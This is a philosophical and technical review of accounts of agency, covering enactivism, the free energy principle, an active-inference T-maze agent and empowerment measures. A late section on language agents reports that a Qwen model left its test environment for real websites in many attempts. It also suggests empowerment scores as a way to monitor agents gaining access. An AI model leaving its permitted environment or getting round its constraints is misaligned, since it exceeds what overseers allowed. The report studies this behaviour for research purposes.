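### Self-maintenance without life

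Barandiaran and colleagues hold that life is sufficient for agency but not necessary. For them, agency depends on organisation, meaning a network of processes that sustain one another and regulate their interactions with their environment. Chemical reactions can form such a network and so, in their view, can patterns of brain activity, loops of sensing and movement, or social habits. Something has to be at risk at the relevant level, but it need not be a life. For example, a habit can die out while the person who had it stays healthy.

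Engineers have found it very hard to build machines that physically produce themselves, so some researchers have instead tried to build robots whose patterns of behaviour sustain themselves. Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese (2022), in *The Problem of Meaning*, call this property "sensorimotor autonomy" and hope that it can ground values and goals much as metabolism does.

A simulation study from the University of Auckland applied the three conditions to a case of this kind. A simple simulated robot's sensors and motors are connected to a program called an iterant deformable sensorimotor medium. The program records what the robot was sensing and doing, and how both were changing. When the robot nears a recorded situation again, the record pushes it to carry on as it did before. Records fade over time but grow stronger when the robot revisits the situation, so a pattern of behaviour survives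 only if performing it tends to bring back the conditions for performing it again.

The candidate agent here is the pattern, not the robot. The study argues that some of these patterns qualify as autonomous individuals and can adapt to environmental changes in ways that benefit their own viability. If that is right, they meet the individuality condition and regulate their interaction with the environment by a norm that comes from their own organisation. To examine how closely this adaptation resembles a bacterium's, the study compares it with both metabolism-dependent and metabolism-independent chemotaxis.

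One could object that the habit is precarious only because a programmer wrote a rule that makes the records fade, and the programmer could delete that rule. But this objection seems weaker than it first appears, because Barandiaran and colleagues require a system to generate its norms, not the physics it lives under, and a bacterium didn't choose the second law of thermodynamics either. A similar question arises for Hamon, Etcheverry and colleagues (2024), who in *Discovering Sensorimotor Agency in Cellular Automata using Diversity Search* looked for self-maintaining individuals in cellular automata, which are grids whose cells all update by the same local rule. They started with no bodies, brains or senses in the simulation and used machine learning to find rules under which robust moving patterns form. They chose the rules precisely because such patterns would result.

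Others draw the boundary of agency more widely or more narrowly. Tomczyk (2025), in *I Act Therefore I Live?*, argues that the enactive concept of agency, unlike the one based on intentions, can be used to show that some groups and human-machine systems are autonomous agents. Soto and Sonnenschein (2025), in *Could Machines Develop Autonomous Agency?*, think it unlikely that machines could develop even minimal agency of their own, and attribute what looks like agency in them to the people who made them. They reason from the history of life, in which organisms have had to find food, avoid being eaten and synthesise their own components. That history explains how agency arose on Earth, but showing that agency couldn't arise another way would take a further argument.

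### The free energy principle

The neuroscientist Karl Friston has developed a much more general account of how things maintain themselves. His free energy principle starts from persistence rather than metabolism. Its premise is that anything that lasts must be distinguishable from its surroundings and spend most of its time within a limited range of states.

A Markov blanket distinguishes a system from its surroundings statistically. It is the set of variables through which the system's inside and outside affect each other. Sensory variables carry influence inwards, and active variables carry it outwards. For the bacterium, the natural choices are its receptors as sensory variables and its flagella as active ones. If we know exactly what the blanket variables are doing, then learning about the chemistry inside the cell doesn't help us predict the sugar outside any better, and vice versa.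 Any set of variables that makes the inside and outside statistically independent in this way is a blanket, whether or not it corresponds to a physical surface such as a membrane.

van Es and Kirchhoff (2021), in *Between pebbles and organisms*, explain the next step. A living bacterium is usually in certain states and almost never in others, so the influences that reach it must also stay within limits. We can therefore assign a probability $p(s)$ to each sensory state $s$. The "surprise" of that state is $-\ln p(s)$, which is high when such a system is rarely in it. (This has nothing to do with feeling surprised.) A system that stays intact keeps its surprise low on average. Surprise is generally too hard to calculate directly, because that would mean considering every external state that could have produced $s$. Free energy, $F$, is an upper limit on it that is easier to handle:

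$$F=-\ln p(s)+D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[q(\eta)\,\|\,p(\eta\mid s)\big]\;\geq\;-\ln p(s)$$

Here $\eta$ is the external state, and $q(\eta)$ is the set of probabilities for it that the system's internal states encode. The $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ term measures how far those probabilities are from the correct ones given $s$. This term is never negative, so $F$ is never below the surprise.

An example with invented numbers may help. A bacterium's surroundings are rich in sugar 80% of the time and poor 20% of the time. Its receptors signal "high" with probability 0.9 in rich surroundings and 0.1 in poor ones. Overall, "high" has a probability of 0.74 and a surprise of 0.30, and "low" has a probability of 0.26 and a surprise of 1.35. Suppose that "low" arrives while the internal states still encode an 80% chance of rich surroundings. The correct figure is now 31%, and the free energy is 1.86. It can fall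 in two ways:

- The internal states change to encode 31%. Free energy falls to 1.35, the lowest value possible for a "low" signal.
- The bacterium swims to a place where the signal is "high", and the internal states adjust again. Free energy falls to 0.30.

Changing the internal states corresponds to perception, and swimming corresponds to action. Active inference is the theory that treats both as ways to keep free energy low. (For agents that plan ahead it uses a related quantity, expected free energy, which scores possible futures.)

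When a model assigns the probability $p(s)$, statisticians call $p(s)$ the evidence for that model, so low surprise means high evidence. Here the model describes the states of a living bacterium, so a bacterium that stays alive acts as if it were gathering evidence for its own existence. Supporters call this "self-evidencing". In Friston's general version, any random system that has a Markov blanket and whose long-run statistics settle down "will appear to actively maintain its structural and dynamical integrity".

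The word "appear" matters because the argument shows only that we can describe a system that persists as minimising free energy, not that the system persists because it does so. Some supporters take the stronger, realist view that organisms really carry out inference by minimising free energy, while others treat the description as a modelling tool. Dennett's critics faced much the same choice over the thermostat's beliefs.

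### Pebbles, eggs and caterpillars

The principle's generality is also a serious problem, because far too many things qualify. A pebble lasts a long time, and we can statistically separate its inside from its outside. Friston and Klaas Stephan anticipated this objection in 2007 and replied that a plant exchanges matter and energy with its surroundings and stays far from equilibrium, whereas a stone is largely at equilibrium. Van Es and Kirchhoff find some merit in this reply, but they note that stones also absorb and release heat. Kiverstein and colleagues add that swinging pendulums and Watt governors, the spinning devices that kept steam engines at a steady speed, can also be modeled as inferring the causes of their observations.

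Van Es and Kirchhoff explain the mathematics with an egg-and-spoon race, in which the egg is the internal states, the spoon's effects on it are the sensory states and the runner is the environment. As long as the egg stays on the spoon, the influences on it stay within tight bounds, as the principle requires of something that persists. But it is the runner who keeps the egg there, so the egg lacks interactional asymmetry, like the kitten whose mother is warming it.

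According to Kiverstein and colleagues, Miguel Aguilera and co-authors turned this kind of worry into a mathematical objection in 2021, arguing that the assumptions behind the free energy principle hold only for systems whose interactions with the environment are symmetrical. If so, the principle leaves out one of the three conditions for agency.

In *Laying down a forking path*, Di Paolo, Thompson and Beer (2022) also reject the idea that a Markov blanket is the same as a living boundary. A cell's boundary exists because the cell's own processes keep making it, whereas a blanket is a statistical relation that may hold without anything producing it. They find a precedent in the cybernetician W. Ross Ashby, who in 1962 suggested letting a large dynamic system run until it settles, splitting it in two, and calling one half "organism" and the other "environment". The "organism" will then seem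 remarkably good at surviving what the "environment" does to it. The exercise leaves it unclear whether there was a real organism or only a division made by the observer.

Their other main objection is that organisms develop over their history, while the free energy principle assumes a steady state, in which the probability of finding the system in each of its states doesn't change over time. A caterpillar that becomes a butterfly doesn't return to the range of states it used to occupy, and describing the butterfly requires variables, such as wing position, that didn't apply to the caterpillar. Barandiaran (2025), in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, similarly writes that in agents, goals take the place of equilibria. Di Paolo and colleagues discuss the principle as its supporters then formulated it. They don't claim to have proved that it can't be repaired, and they don't object to using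 its methods to analyse data.

### Whether each account needs the other

Kiverstein and colleagues think it is too soon to call the two frameworks incompatible. They distinguish "mere" active inference from "adaptive" active inference. Two pendulums that swing in sync can be described as inferring each other's states, but this is only a description, and neither can change its relation to the other. A system capable of adaptive active inference selects actions that change its relation to its surroundings. Their example is a 2020 simulation by Alexander Tschantz and colleagues, in which an artificial agent learned to perform chemotaxis by minimising expected free energy.

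On history, they reply that adaptive systems tend to be metastable, meaning they keep forming large-scale patterns of coordination and then leaving them. Such a system revisits its usual states on average, as the principle requires, but its path through them can still depend on what happened earlier. Kiverstein and colleagues acknowledge that, as far as they know, nobody had yet built the formal models that would show this.

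They conclude that the free energy principle needs the enactive account of what it takes for things to matter to a system, and that enactive researchers need the principle's mathematics to formalize that account. In response to the pebble example, van Es and Kirchhoff similarly propose adding the enactive idea of a precarious, mutually dependent network to the Markov blanket, since the pebble has a blanket but no such network.

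This division of labour is reasonable, but it largely favours the enactive account. If the network separates a bacterium from a pebble, then the network is what makes the bacterium an agent, and free energy is a way to model it. The chemotaxis simulation has the same limitation. It shows that a system can learn to regulate its surroundings to get the observations it prefers, but modellers normally write those preferences in, and no simulated metabolism has to fail if the agent gets them wrong. The enactive account, however, still has few measurements. Barandiaran and colleagues say that an ideal definition would let us identify the system and its norms almost automatically in a model with unlabelled variables, and they admit that theirs doesn't yet do this.

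### Boundaries that depend on the observer

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, David Abel and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, start from the account of Barandiaran and colleagues but split normativity into having a goal and adapting in pursuit of it. They argue that each of the resulting four conditions holds only relative to a choice that somebody has to make, and they call a set of these choices a reference frame. They would therefore doubt that any definition could settle by itself whether a system is an agent.

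- Boundary: the physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person with a stick, which we can count as part of the person or part of the world, depending on the activity. With a learning program, we could draw the line around the whole neural network or only its last few layers.
- Source of action: as Kenton and colleagues acknowledged about their own test for agents, the verdict depends on which variables are in the causal model.
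- Goal: any behaviour fits some goal. A broken thermostat that outputs 20°C whatever happens could have the goal of outputting 20°C, and a rock could have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. We need some further principle, such as simplicity or usefulness, to exclude these.
- Adaptation: a fixed rule gives different outputs for different inputs, which looks adaptive, but it always gives the same output for the same input, which looks rigid.

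Abel and colleagues describe this as a philosophical argument and leave both a formal definition of a frame and a proof for later work.

Barandiaran and colleagues answered the point about boundaries in 2009. If a system is an individual only because an observer says so, then something must make the observer an individual too, and appealing to another observer starts an infinite regress. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) repeats this argument. It isn't decisive, because someone who thinks that all boundaries are relative can say the same about observers. A better reply is that Barandiaran and colleagues draw boundaries according to what depends on what, and we can ignore those dependencies but don't create them by choosing a frame. A person who loses Bohr's stick carries on living, but when a cell's membrane is destroyed, the reactions inside that maintained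 it stop.

Abel and colleagues show that behaviour alone leaves goals underdetermined, but this argument is even weaker against Barandiaran and colleagues, who don't infer norms from behaviour. They look at whether a process helps keep the system going, which is why the bacterium can have a norm that it fails to meet. A rock has no processes that keep it going, so it has no norms of this kind.

Some dependence on the observer remains. Barandiaran and colleagues concede that the modeller often decides whether something counts as a variable of the interaction or as a condition on it, and their definition of interactional asymmetry relies on that distinction. They also ask whether features of the environment that depend on the agent should count as part of it. A beaver maintains its dam and the dam helps keep the beaver alive, so it isn't obvious why the dam falls outside the network. This matters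 less for a bacterium, because its membrane is such a good candidate for the boundary, but it would matter a lot for software spread over many machines.

### The charge that biological agency is empty

DiFrisco and Gawne (2025) raise a different objection in *Biological agency*. They argue that identifying which organisms are agents explains nothing, even if we can do it. They evaluate claims that all organisms are capable of goal-directed, self-determining activity that neither mechanisms nor natural selection can explain. They recognise two kinds of goal-directedness. The cognitive kind involves mental representations of goals and may exist in only a few lineages with complex nervous systems. The other kind is simply adaptation. Bacteria swim towards sugar because ancestors that did so left more descendants, which leaves nothing more to explain about the bacterium's purposes.

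DiFrisco and Gawne give a good example of how little the word "choice" can add to an account of a bacterium changing its diet. *E. coli* has a cluster of genes, the lac operon, which switches on when lactose is available and glucose is scarce. The system has two stable states, and signals from the two sugars determine which one it settles into. Some purely chemical reactions also switch between stable regimes, and nobody calls them agents. DiFrisco and Gawne also think that claims about the organism "as a whole" causing its own behaviour are impossible to test, because an experimenter can't alter the whole without altering some part.

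This criticism affects Barandiaran and colleagues less than it might seem. DiFrisco and Gawne mainly target the claim that agency escapes mechanistic explanation, whereas *Defining Agency* offers a mechanism. DiFrisco and Gawne even call it defensible to say that a cell's parts depend on each other and together maintain the cell. They object that accounts of agency built on that idea don't need the word "agency". The requirement that the whole system regulate itself is more vulnerable, because it is very close to the sort of claim they consider untestable.

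In *A response to 'Biological agency'*, the science writer Philip Ball argues that it is a category error to treat agency as a rival to mechanistic explanation. As he uses the term, agency is a phenomenon that needs a mechanistic explanation, like photosynthesis or the melting of ice. Natural selection explains why foxes chase hares, but not which way a particular hare will turn or how a fox weighs its hunger against the effort of a chase. In his view, evolution gives organisms goals, but we still have to explain how they pursue them. Ball agrees that some proponents of agency have claimed too much, and that we need a way to identify goals other than by looking at what an organism ends up doing.

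Bourrat and Barron (2026), in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, take a position somewhere between the two. They think explanations in terms of goals can be shorter and easier to work with than step-by-step ones, and can suggest hypotheses about how something works, but risk leaving things out. Like the intentional stance, their view supports talking about goals because it is useful, which doesn't settle whether the bacterium's goals are its own.

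For that question, the important disagreement is over whether norms come from natural selection or from self-maintenance, and some cases fit one account better than the other. If chemists assembled a working bacterium from scratch, it would have no ancestors, so natural selection could not have given it any goals. An enactive researcher would say that sugar was good for it from the start, which seems the more natural verdict. But DiFrisco and Gawne describe *Antechinus*, a genus of small marsupials whose males mate so frantically in the breeding season that they develop anaemia and internal bleeding and die soon afterwards. Males that researchers kept away from females lived longer. Selection easily explains this behaviour, but on an account that derives norms from self-maintenance, the male seems to be failing badly at what he is trying hardest to do.

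## A simulated agent in a T-maze and the criteria from active inference

Most software loses nothing when it fails, so it has few goals under an account that derives goals from self-maintenance. Wilson and colleagues, who published their three criteria in April 2026, don't require a system to have anything to lose. They start from the standard theory of action, in which beliefs and desires cause an agent's actions, and look for parts of a computer program that could play those two roles. They find them in active inference, where a system acts on one set of probabilities for how the world is and another for what it prefers to observe. Their example is a simulated agent looking for cheese in a T-shaped maze.

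The method, called computational phenotyping, comes from computational psychiatry, where researchers build a simulated agent that behaves like a patient and see which of its parameters account for the symptoms. Wilson and colleagues hope to use it to identify the parameters that make a system an agent, whether or not its engineers built it on active inference.

### Intentionality, rationality and explainability

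The three criteria are:

- Intentionality: the system grounds its actions in its own mental states, such as beliefs, desires, intentions or plans.
- Rationality: its decisions follow, logically or probabilistically, from its understanding of the world.
- Explainability: an observer can explain its actions as effects of those mental states and that understanding.

The woman in Davidson's example, who switches on the light because she wants to see, meets all three criteria. Her action comes from her own desire and belief, it makes sense given what she knows about the switch, and a housemate who knew what she believed and wanted could explain why the light came on.

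Wilson and colleagues keep autonomy, but treat it as more or less the same thing as intentionality. They write that an action performed on someone else's behalf is not fully autonomous, because it conforms to the other person's mental states. They also say that as driving automation rises from level 0 to level 5 on the industry's scale, the intentional decision passes from the driver to the car. These two remarks don't fit together very well. A level 5 taxi decides when to brake and which road to take, but it still goes where the passenger wants, so by the first remark it isn't fully autonomous.

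They pair rationality with adaptivity in a similar way. Both depend on a world model, which is a system's internal representation of how its surroundings work and would respond to its actions. The more accurate the model, the better the system can predict the effects of each action.

### Beliefs and preferences as probabilities

The world model in the example is a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. In a POMDP, the world is always in one of several states, which the agent can't see directly. It gets observations that depend on the state, and it chooses actions that affect what the next state will be. One table of numbers gives the probability of each observation in each state, and another gives the probability of moving from one state to another under each action. ("Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and the action, not on anything earlier.)

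The agent's beliefs are its posterior probabilities for the hidden states, which take its observations into account. Its desires are also probabilities. The designer gives each observation a prior probability, and the agent acts to make observations with high priors likely. Some philosophers have worried that this turns desires into a kind of belief. Wilson and colleagues reply that the two remain distinct, because an agent can believe it is probably in a state without cheese and still have a strong prior preference for observing cheese. In their view, beliefs should change to fit the world, while desires lead the agent to change the world.

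The agent then scores its possible plans by expected free energy. Friston, Salvatori and colleagues (2023), in *Active Inference and Intentional Behaviour*, give a formula for it, which for a plan $u$ and a fixed world model comes to

$$G(u)=-\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{Q}\big[\ln Q(s\mid o,u)-\ln Q(s\mid u)\big]}_{\text{expected information gain}}\;-\;\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{Q}\big[\ln P(o\mid c)\big]}_{\text{expected log-preference}}$$

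Here $s$ is the hidden state after the action, $o$ is the observation the agent will get, and $Q$ represents the agent's predictions. $P(o\mid c)$ is the preference for an observation, and $c$ is the set of numbers that determine the preferences. The first term compares what the agent would believe about the state after the observation with what it would believe before, so it is large for a plan that would greatly reduce the agent's uncertainty about the state. The second is the average log-preference for the observations the agent expects. Both terms have minus signs, so a good plan has a low $G$. $-G$, which is information gain plus preference, is easier to work with, and the best plan is the one with the highest score.

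The program's beliefs and preferences are supposed to provide intentionality, and its choice of the plan with the lowest expected free energy provides rationality. The program meets the third criterion, explainability, because an observer can inspect its beliefs, its preferences and each plan's score to reconstruct why it acted as it did.

### Choosing between the cue and the cheese

The agent can go Left or Right into an arm of the maze, or down to a cue. The simulation puts cheese in one arm at random and a shock in the other. The agent can observe the cheese, the shock, or one of the cue's two signals, "Left" and "Right", which show where the cheese is. Both arms are traps, so an agent that enters one keeps observing the same thing whatever it does next. The task lasts two steps, and the best strategy is to visit the cue and then go to the cheese.

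Wilson and colleagues let the agent plan only one step ahead. An agent that planned two steps ahead would visit the cue because doing so leads to cheese. The one-step agent's plan ends before the cheese, so it will visit the cue only if information has value in itself.

The calculation below uses numbers invented for this report. The log-preferences are +2 for cheese, −2 for shock and 0 for each of the cue's signals, which correspond to probabilities of about 78%, 1.4% and 10.5%. Only the differences between log-preferences matter, because adding the same amount to all of them changes every plan's score equally. Information is measured in nats, the unit used with natural logarithms, and one bit is 0.693 nats.

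If the agent goes Left, it gets cheese or shock with equal probability, so its average log-preference is (2 − 2)/2 = 0. In Wilson and colleagues' model, it gains no information there because both arms count as a single hidden state. The cue also has a log-preference of 0, but its signal turns a 50/50 belief into certainty, an information gain of ln 2, or 0.693.

| Log-preferences | Action | Information gain | Expected preference | Score (−G) |
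|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese +2, shock −2 | Left or Right | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cheese +2, shock −2 | Cue | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Cheese +4, shock −2 | Left or Right | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Cheese +4, shock −2 | Cue | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 |

With the first set of preferences, the agent goes to the cue first. If the signal is "Right", then at the second step Right scores 2, Left scores −2 and staying at the cue scores 0, so it goes to the cheese. With the second set, it prefers cheese so strongly that it risks choosing an arm immediately, without checking the cue.

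The gamble is a mistake according to the agent's own preferences. Over both steps, going into an arm is worth 2 on average, since the agent observes the cheese or the shock twice. Visiting the cue first is worth 0.693 for the information and then 4 for the cheese, or about 4.7. The agent has the right beliefs about the maze and follows the formula correctly, but it looks only one step ahead. The information term only roughly substitutes for planning further ahead, and a strong enough preference outweighs it.

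The cue's advantage in the first case also depends on how the designers defined the hidden states. Wilson and colleagues treat the arms as one state that produces cheese or shock with equal probability, so the agent learns nothing about the state by finding cheese there. But an agent that finds cheese in an arm will keep finding it. A model would capture this if it had one state for "cheese from now on" and another for "shock from now on". Entering an arm would then also yield 0.693 nats of information, and Left, Right and Cue would tie.

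Da Costa, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Active Inference as a Model of Agency*, describe a similar maze in which the agent also learns where the reward is by entering either arm. One arm pays $1,000 per step and the other costs $1,000 per step, and the agent is free to leave. An agent that maximises reward plus information gain has no reason to prefer the cue to either arm, and it ends up with $2,000, $1,000 or nothing, each with probability one third. They report that their own agent always goes to the cue first and finishes with exactly $1,000. It splits expected free energy differently, into risk (how far the predicted course of events is from the preferred one) and ambiguity (how uncertain the observations would be even if the agent knew the hidden states). In their derivation, information gain plus preference gives only a bound on expected free energy. They attribute the agent's caution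 to its aversion to risk, but this doesn't obviously follow, because a gain and a loss of equal size also seem to cancel in their risk term.

### Whether the maze agent meets the criteria

There is a fairly good case that the agent has intentionality on the standard theory of action. The maze program has separate numbers for its beliefs and its preferences, and changing the preference for cheese from 2 to 4 changes what it does first. By contrast, when someone says that a thermostat "wants" warmth, there may be nothing inside it that the word refers to. The program's preferences can affect its action only through the score, which leaves little room for a case like Davidson's climber, whose desire and belief unnerved him so much that he lost his grip.

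It is harder to say that the preference is about cheese. If someone renamed the first observation "profit" and the second "loss", the program would run as before. Dennett made a similar point about the thermostat, whose mechanism could equally well regulate the water in a tank.

The preference also came from the researchers, who fixed the agent's beliefs at the true probabilities and made it like cheese and dislike shock. Its mental states are its "own" in the sense that the program stores them, but a thermostat also stores its setpoint. Wilson and colleagues say that an action on another's behalf isn't fully autonomous, but they give no reason to think that the agent isn't looking for cheese on their behalf. A bacterium eventually dies if it finds no sugar, whereas nothing happens to this program if it never finds cheese.

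Rationality is a strange test because no active inference agent can fail it. Wilson and colleagues write that rationality is "guaranteed given the agent's generative model", which consists of its world model and preferences. If the agent does something odd, they attribute this to false beliefs, unusual preferences or wrong assumptions in the model, never to how it decides. The criterion therefore can't distinguish better active inference agents from worse ones. The gambler in the maze would count as rational, though a planner with the same preferences that looked one step further ahead would do much better.

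Explainability depends on the observer as well as the system. If a company encrypted the maze program, outsiders could no longer trace its choices, but it would make the same choices for the same reasons. People are not very transparent either, even to themselves, yet we don't usually doubt that they are agents. Davidson required that beliefs and desires cause the action, which can be true even when nobody can find out what they were. Explainability is very useful to anyone supervising a system, but making it a condition on agency seems to confuse having reasons with having reasons that others can read.

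### Empowerment

To measure degrees of agency, Wilson and colleagues use empowerment, which one of them, Daniel Polani, introduced with two other researchers in 2005. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, explain the idea by asking whether it is better to own a corkscrew. Most people would say yes, even with no bottle to open, because it is good to have options. Empowerment expresses this as the maximum information, in bits, that a system's actions can carry about what it will observe next:

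$$\text{Empowerment}=\max_{p(a)}I(A;O)=\max_{p(a)}\big[H(O)-H(O\mid A)\big]$$

$A$ is the action and $O$ is the next observation. $H(O)$ is the uncertainty about the observation before we know the action, and $H(O\mid A)$ is the uncertainty that remains once we know it. The difference is the information that the action carries about the observation. We then look for the action probabilities, $p(a)$, that maximize this difference, whether or not the agent would ever choose actions with those probabilities.

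At the start of the maze, Left and Right each lead to cheese or shock with equal probability, and Cue leads to one of its two signals with equal probability. Each action therefore leaves one bit of uncertainty about the outcome, so $H(O\mid A)=1$. If the agent visits the cue with probability $q$, then $H(O)=1+h(q)$, where $h(q)$ is the uncertainty of a coin that lands heads with probability $q$. The difference, $h(q)$, is at most 1 bit, reached at $q=0.5$, because the agent cannot tell Left from Right by their results.

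| Situation | Left leads to | Right leads to | Cue leads to | Empowerment | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | Cheese or shock | Cheese or shock | Either signal | log₂ 2 = 1 bit | Intermediate agency |
| In an arm, having found cheese | Cheese | Cheese | Cheese | log₂ 1 = 0 bits | Zero or low agency |
| At the cue, having seen "Right" | Shock | Cheese | "Right" | log₂ 3 ≈ 1.585 bits | High agency |

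In the last two rows each action has one certain result, so empowerment is just the logarithm of the number of different results.

Wilson and colleagues take these values to support a more general hypothesis, that reducing uncertainty increases empowerment. If that is right, an agent that minimises free energy will also gain empowerment, so designers don't need to make it a separate objective.

Salge and colleagues cite a proof that an agent that can tell its possible situations apart has, on average across them, at least as much empowerment as one that can't. The increase from 1 bit to 1.585 bits is a case where telling them apart helps. But an agent also has to go somewhere to get information, and that place may be a trap. In the version of the maze where the arms provide information, entering an arm resolves as much uncertainty as visiting the cue but reduces empowerment to zero.

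*Artificial Agency Program* (2026), a research agenda, also expects prediction, empowerment and task reward to diverge in many settings, such as when the agent can observe very little of its environment. In *Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments*, Kapelko (2026) defines an agent by an objective that explicitly includes empowerment. The objective is a weighted sum of three terms: curiosity, empowerment, and a term for any inner optimisers, which are parts of a trained system that pursue objectives of their own. As he prints it, the system minimises the sum, so the weight on empowerment would have to be negative. In his view, curiosity keeps the agent's history unpredictable and empowerment keeps the agent in control. He concedes that the definition rests on "rather weak formal grounds" and reports no experiments.

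### Whether the score belongs to the agent or its situation

All three scores in the table belong to the same agent, which has intermediate agency at the start, high agency at the cue, and none once it reaches the cheese it wanted. Its beliefs and preferences are no less like an agent's than before. It has only moved to a place it can't leave, and a person locked in a cell doesn't stop being an agent either.

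This is roughly what we should expect from how other papers define empowerment. Salge and colleagues say that it assigns a value to each state of the world. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2014) adds that an agent's possible futures are "essentially a property of the environmental dynamics". *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) treats empowerment as a property of a body in its surroundings, "not meant to score a particular controller implementation". *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) describes the maximisation over actions as a way to score a state, not a model of what anyone will do.

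Wilson and colleagues partly answer this by distinguishing objective empowerment, which uses the true probabilities, from subjective empowerment, which uses the agent's beliefs. If two agents are at the cue and only one understands the signal, that agent has a subjective empowerment of 1.585 bits. The other still can't tell Left from Right and has only 1 bit. This difference does come from the agents, since both are in the same place.

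But subjective empowerment also goes up when an agent is confidently wrong. A superstitious agent that is sure the cheese is always on the left would expect three different results from its three actions. It would score 1.585 bits at the start without visiting the cue and get a shock half the time. The simulation avoids this problem by giving the agent true beliefs, which makes subjective and objective empowerment equal.

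The scores also depend on which observations the designer lists. In pymdp, a standard software package for active inference, the T-maze agent observes its position, any reward and the cue, which makes 24 possible combinations. Since each action takes the agent to a different position, empowerment is already at its maximum at the start. Wilson and colleagues report this and say they designed a smaller maze partly for that reason. They suggest counting only the kinds of observation that the agent has preferences about, such as reward. The 2014 paper by Salge and colleagues had already described how a designer can focus empowerment on chosen sensors, such as those that register location. Tying the choice to the agent's preferences seems a real improvement, but the measure of agency then depends on preferences set by someone other than the agent.

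The distinction between potential and actual empowerment raises a further problem. Potential empowerment assumes that the agent is free to choose any action, while actual empowerment takes account of what it wants. A footballer with the ball could send it almost anywhere, but in front of an open goal her wish to score leaves her one real option. By the second measure, Wilson and colleagues concede, a cheese-loving active inference agent "would always have 0 empowerment", because it always visits the cue and then goes to the cheese. Actual empowerment therefore gives the lowest possible score to an agent that reliably pursues what it wants. That can't be right as a measure of agency, because someone who would never take a bribe is no less an agent than someone who might.

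(The zero assumes that the agent always takes the best plan. Active inference models sometimes choose at random instead, with probabilities that rise with each plan's score. With the first set of invented preferences, the maze agent would then visit the cue only half the time, and its actual empowerment would be above zero because it was less consistent.)

### Empowerment in language agents

Wilson and colleagues did not test any language models. Their method would be hard to apply to one, because its weights don't contain separate lists of beliefs and preferences. An analyst would have to infer both from its behaviour, as psychiatrists do with patients. This is difficult because different combinations of beliefs and preferences can explain the same behaviour.

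Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, estimated a version of empowerment by measuring how much information a language agent's actions carry about later states when it acts as it normally does, rather than under the best possible choice of actions. Counting states directly doesn't work well with text, since "the agent is at (1,2)" and "located at x=1, y=2" describe the same state. The researchers therefore trained a neural network to convert descriptions into numerical codes and estimate the information from those.

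The researchers first measured empowerment in two text-based games: moving around a small grid with obstacles, and the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves disks between rods. Agents with higher empowerment tended to earn more reward. When the researchers removed the instruction to reason step by step before acting, empowerment on the grid fell from 0.19 to 0.01 bits. They then tested GPT-4o and three other models on four kinds of web-browsing task. Empowerment again correlated closely with reward in three of them, but not in online shopping, perhaps because the hard part there was reasoning about prices rather than navigating the site.

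The failures are more informative about agency. A Qwen model did badly on tasks involving a copy of Reddit but had quite high empowerment. In 40% of its attempts, it had left the test environment for outside websites, including the real Reddit, where it could reach many states unrelated to the task. In a customer-service test that every model nearly always failed, the smallest models had the highest empowerment. They invented many kinds of invalid commands and got correspondingly varied error messages. An action that produces a distinctive error carries plenty of information about what comes next, but it is hardly a sign of agency.

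The measure picked out successful logins very well. Song and colleagues changed the shopping site so that an agent had to find a username and password on a hidden page before it could use the administrator's panel. GPT-4o with a short memory logged in on 137 of 182 attempts. Estimated empowerment averaged 0.268 bits for typing valid details and −0.094 bits for typing invalid ones. (True values can't be negative, but these are approximations.) The estimate needed no information about the task's reward, so a monitor might be able to detect that an agent is gaining access to something without knowing in advance what to look for.

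It would not show why the agent sought the access. An agent that always did the same thing in the same state would score zero here too, so a positive score requires its actions to vary. In the two games, Song and colleagues gave the agents a random goal each time, which presumably produced a good part of the variation. To that extent, a high score shows how well an agent turns an assigned goal into results.

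### From external limits to shaping preferences

Wilson and colleagues conclude from the three scores that AI governance has to move from external limits to preferences as an agent's empowerment rises. They say an agent with zero empowerment responds only to external controls such as physical constraints, while one with an intermediate score also responds to the shaping of its preferences. For an agent with high empowerment, they recommend "internalist" governance, meaning social, normative or other input that engages its model and changes what it prefers.

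The lower end of this scale makes sense, because changing what an agent wants can't change what happens to it when every action has the same result. Preferences clearly matter at the start of the maze, where raising the value of cheese from 2 to 4 made a careful agent take risks.

The conclusion about the upper end doesn't follow. A wall across the right arm would keep the agent from the cheese just as well after it has visited the cue as before. Knowing more about the maze helps the agent choose among open routes but doesn't get it past a wall. The conclusion is more plausible for an agent that can find ways around its constraints, as the Qwen model did when it left the test environment, but nothing like that is possible in the maze. It is also unclear how a regulator would use a score that goes from 1 to 1.585 to 0 in two moves.

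Shaping an agent's preferences also requires a method for changing them. In the maze, a researcher can edit a few numbers. A language model would need further training or different instructions, and we can't learn from the maze how reliably either would work.

### Grading agents by how they plan

Another approach in the same tradition is to grade the way a system chooses, which at least belongs to the system. Friston and colleagues distinguish three kinds of behaviour:

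- Reactive behaviour responds to the present situation without anticipating what will follow. They put thermostats here, along with simple learning programs that look up the best action for each state in a table.
- Sentient behaviour depends on predictions of what the system would observe after each action. Insects might be capable of it. ("Sentient" is a technical term here and doesn't imply feelings.)
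- Intentional behaviour aims at a particular end state, which may be many steps away. Mammals might be capable of it.

An intentional agent plans backwards from its goal. It marks every state from which it could reach the goal in one step, then every state from which it could reach one of those in one step, and so on until it has marked its present state. It then avoids any move to a state from which it could no longer reach the goal in time. This lets it pursue a distant goal without examining every possible route.

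By these definitions the T-maze agent is sentient but not intentional, because it plans one step ahead with preferences about observations and has no intended end state. Karl Friston is an author of both papers, but they define intentionality differently. Wilson and colleagues use the word in Davidson's sense, for action caused by beliefs and desires, and the agent meets that criterion. Friston and colleagues use it for pursuing a definite end. Their definition is very demanding in that it requires precise beliefs about hidden states, and they accept that a baby could not, by definition, act intentionally.

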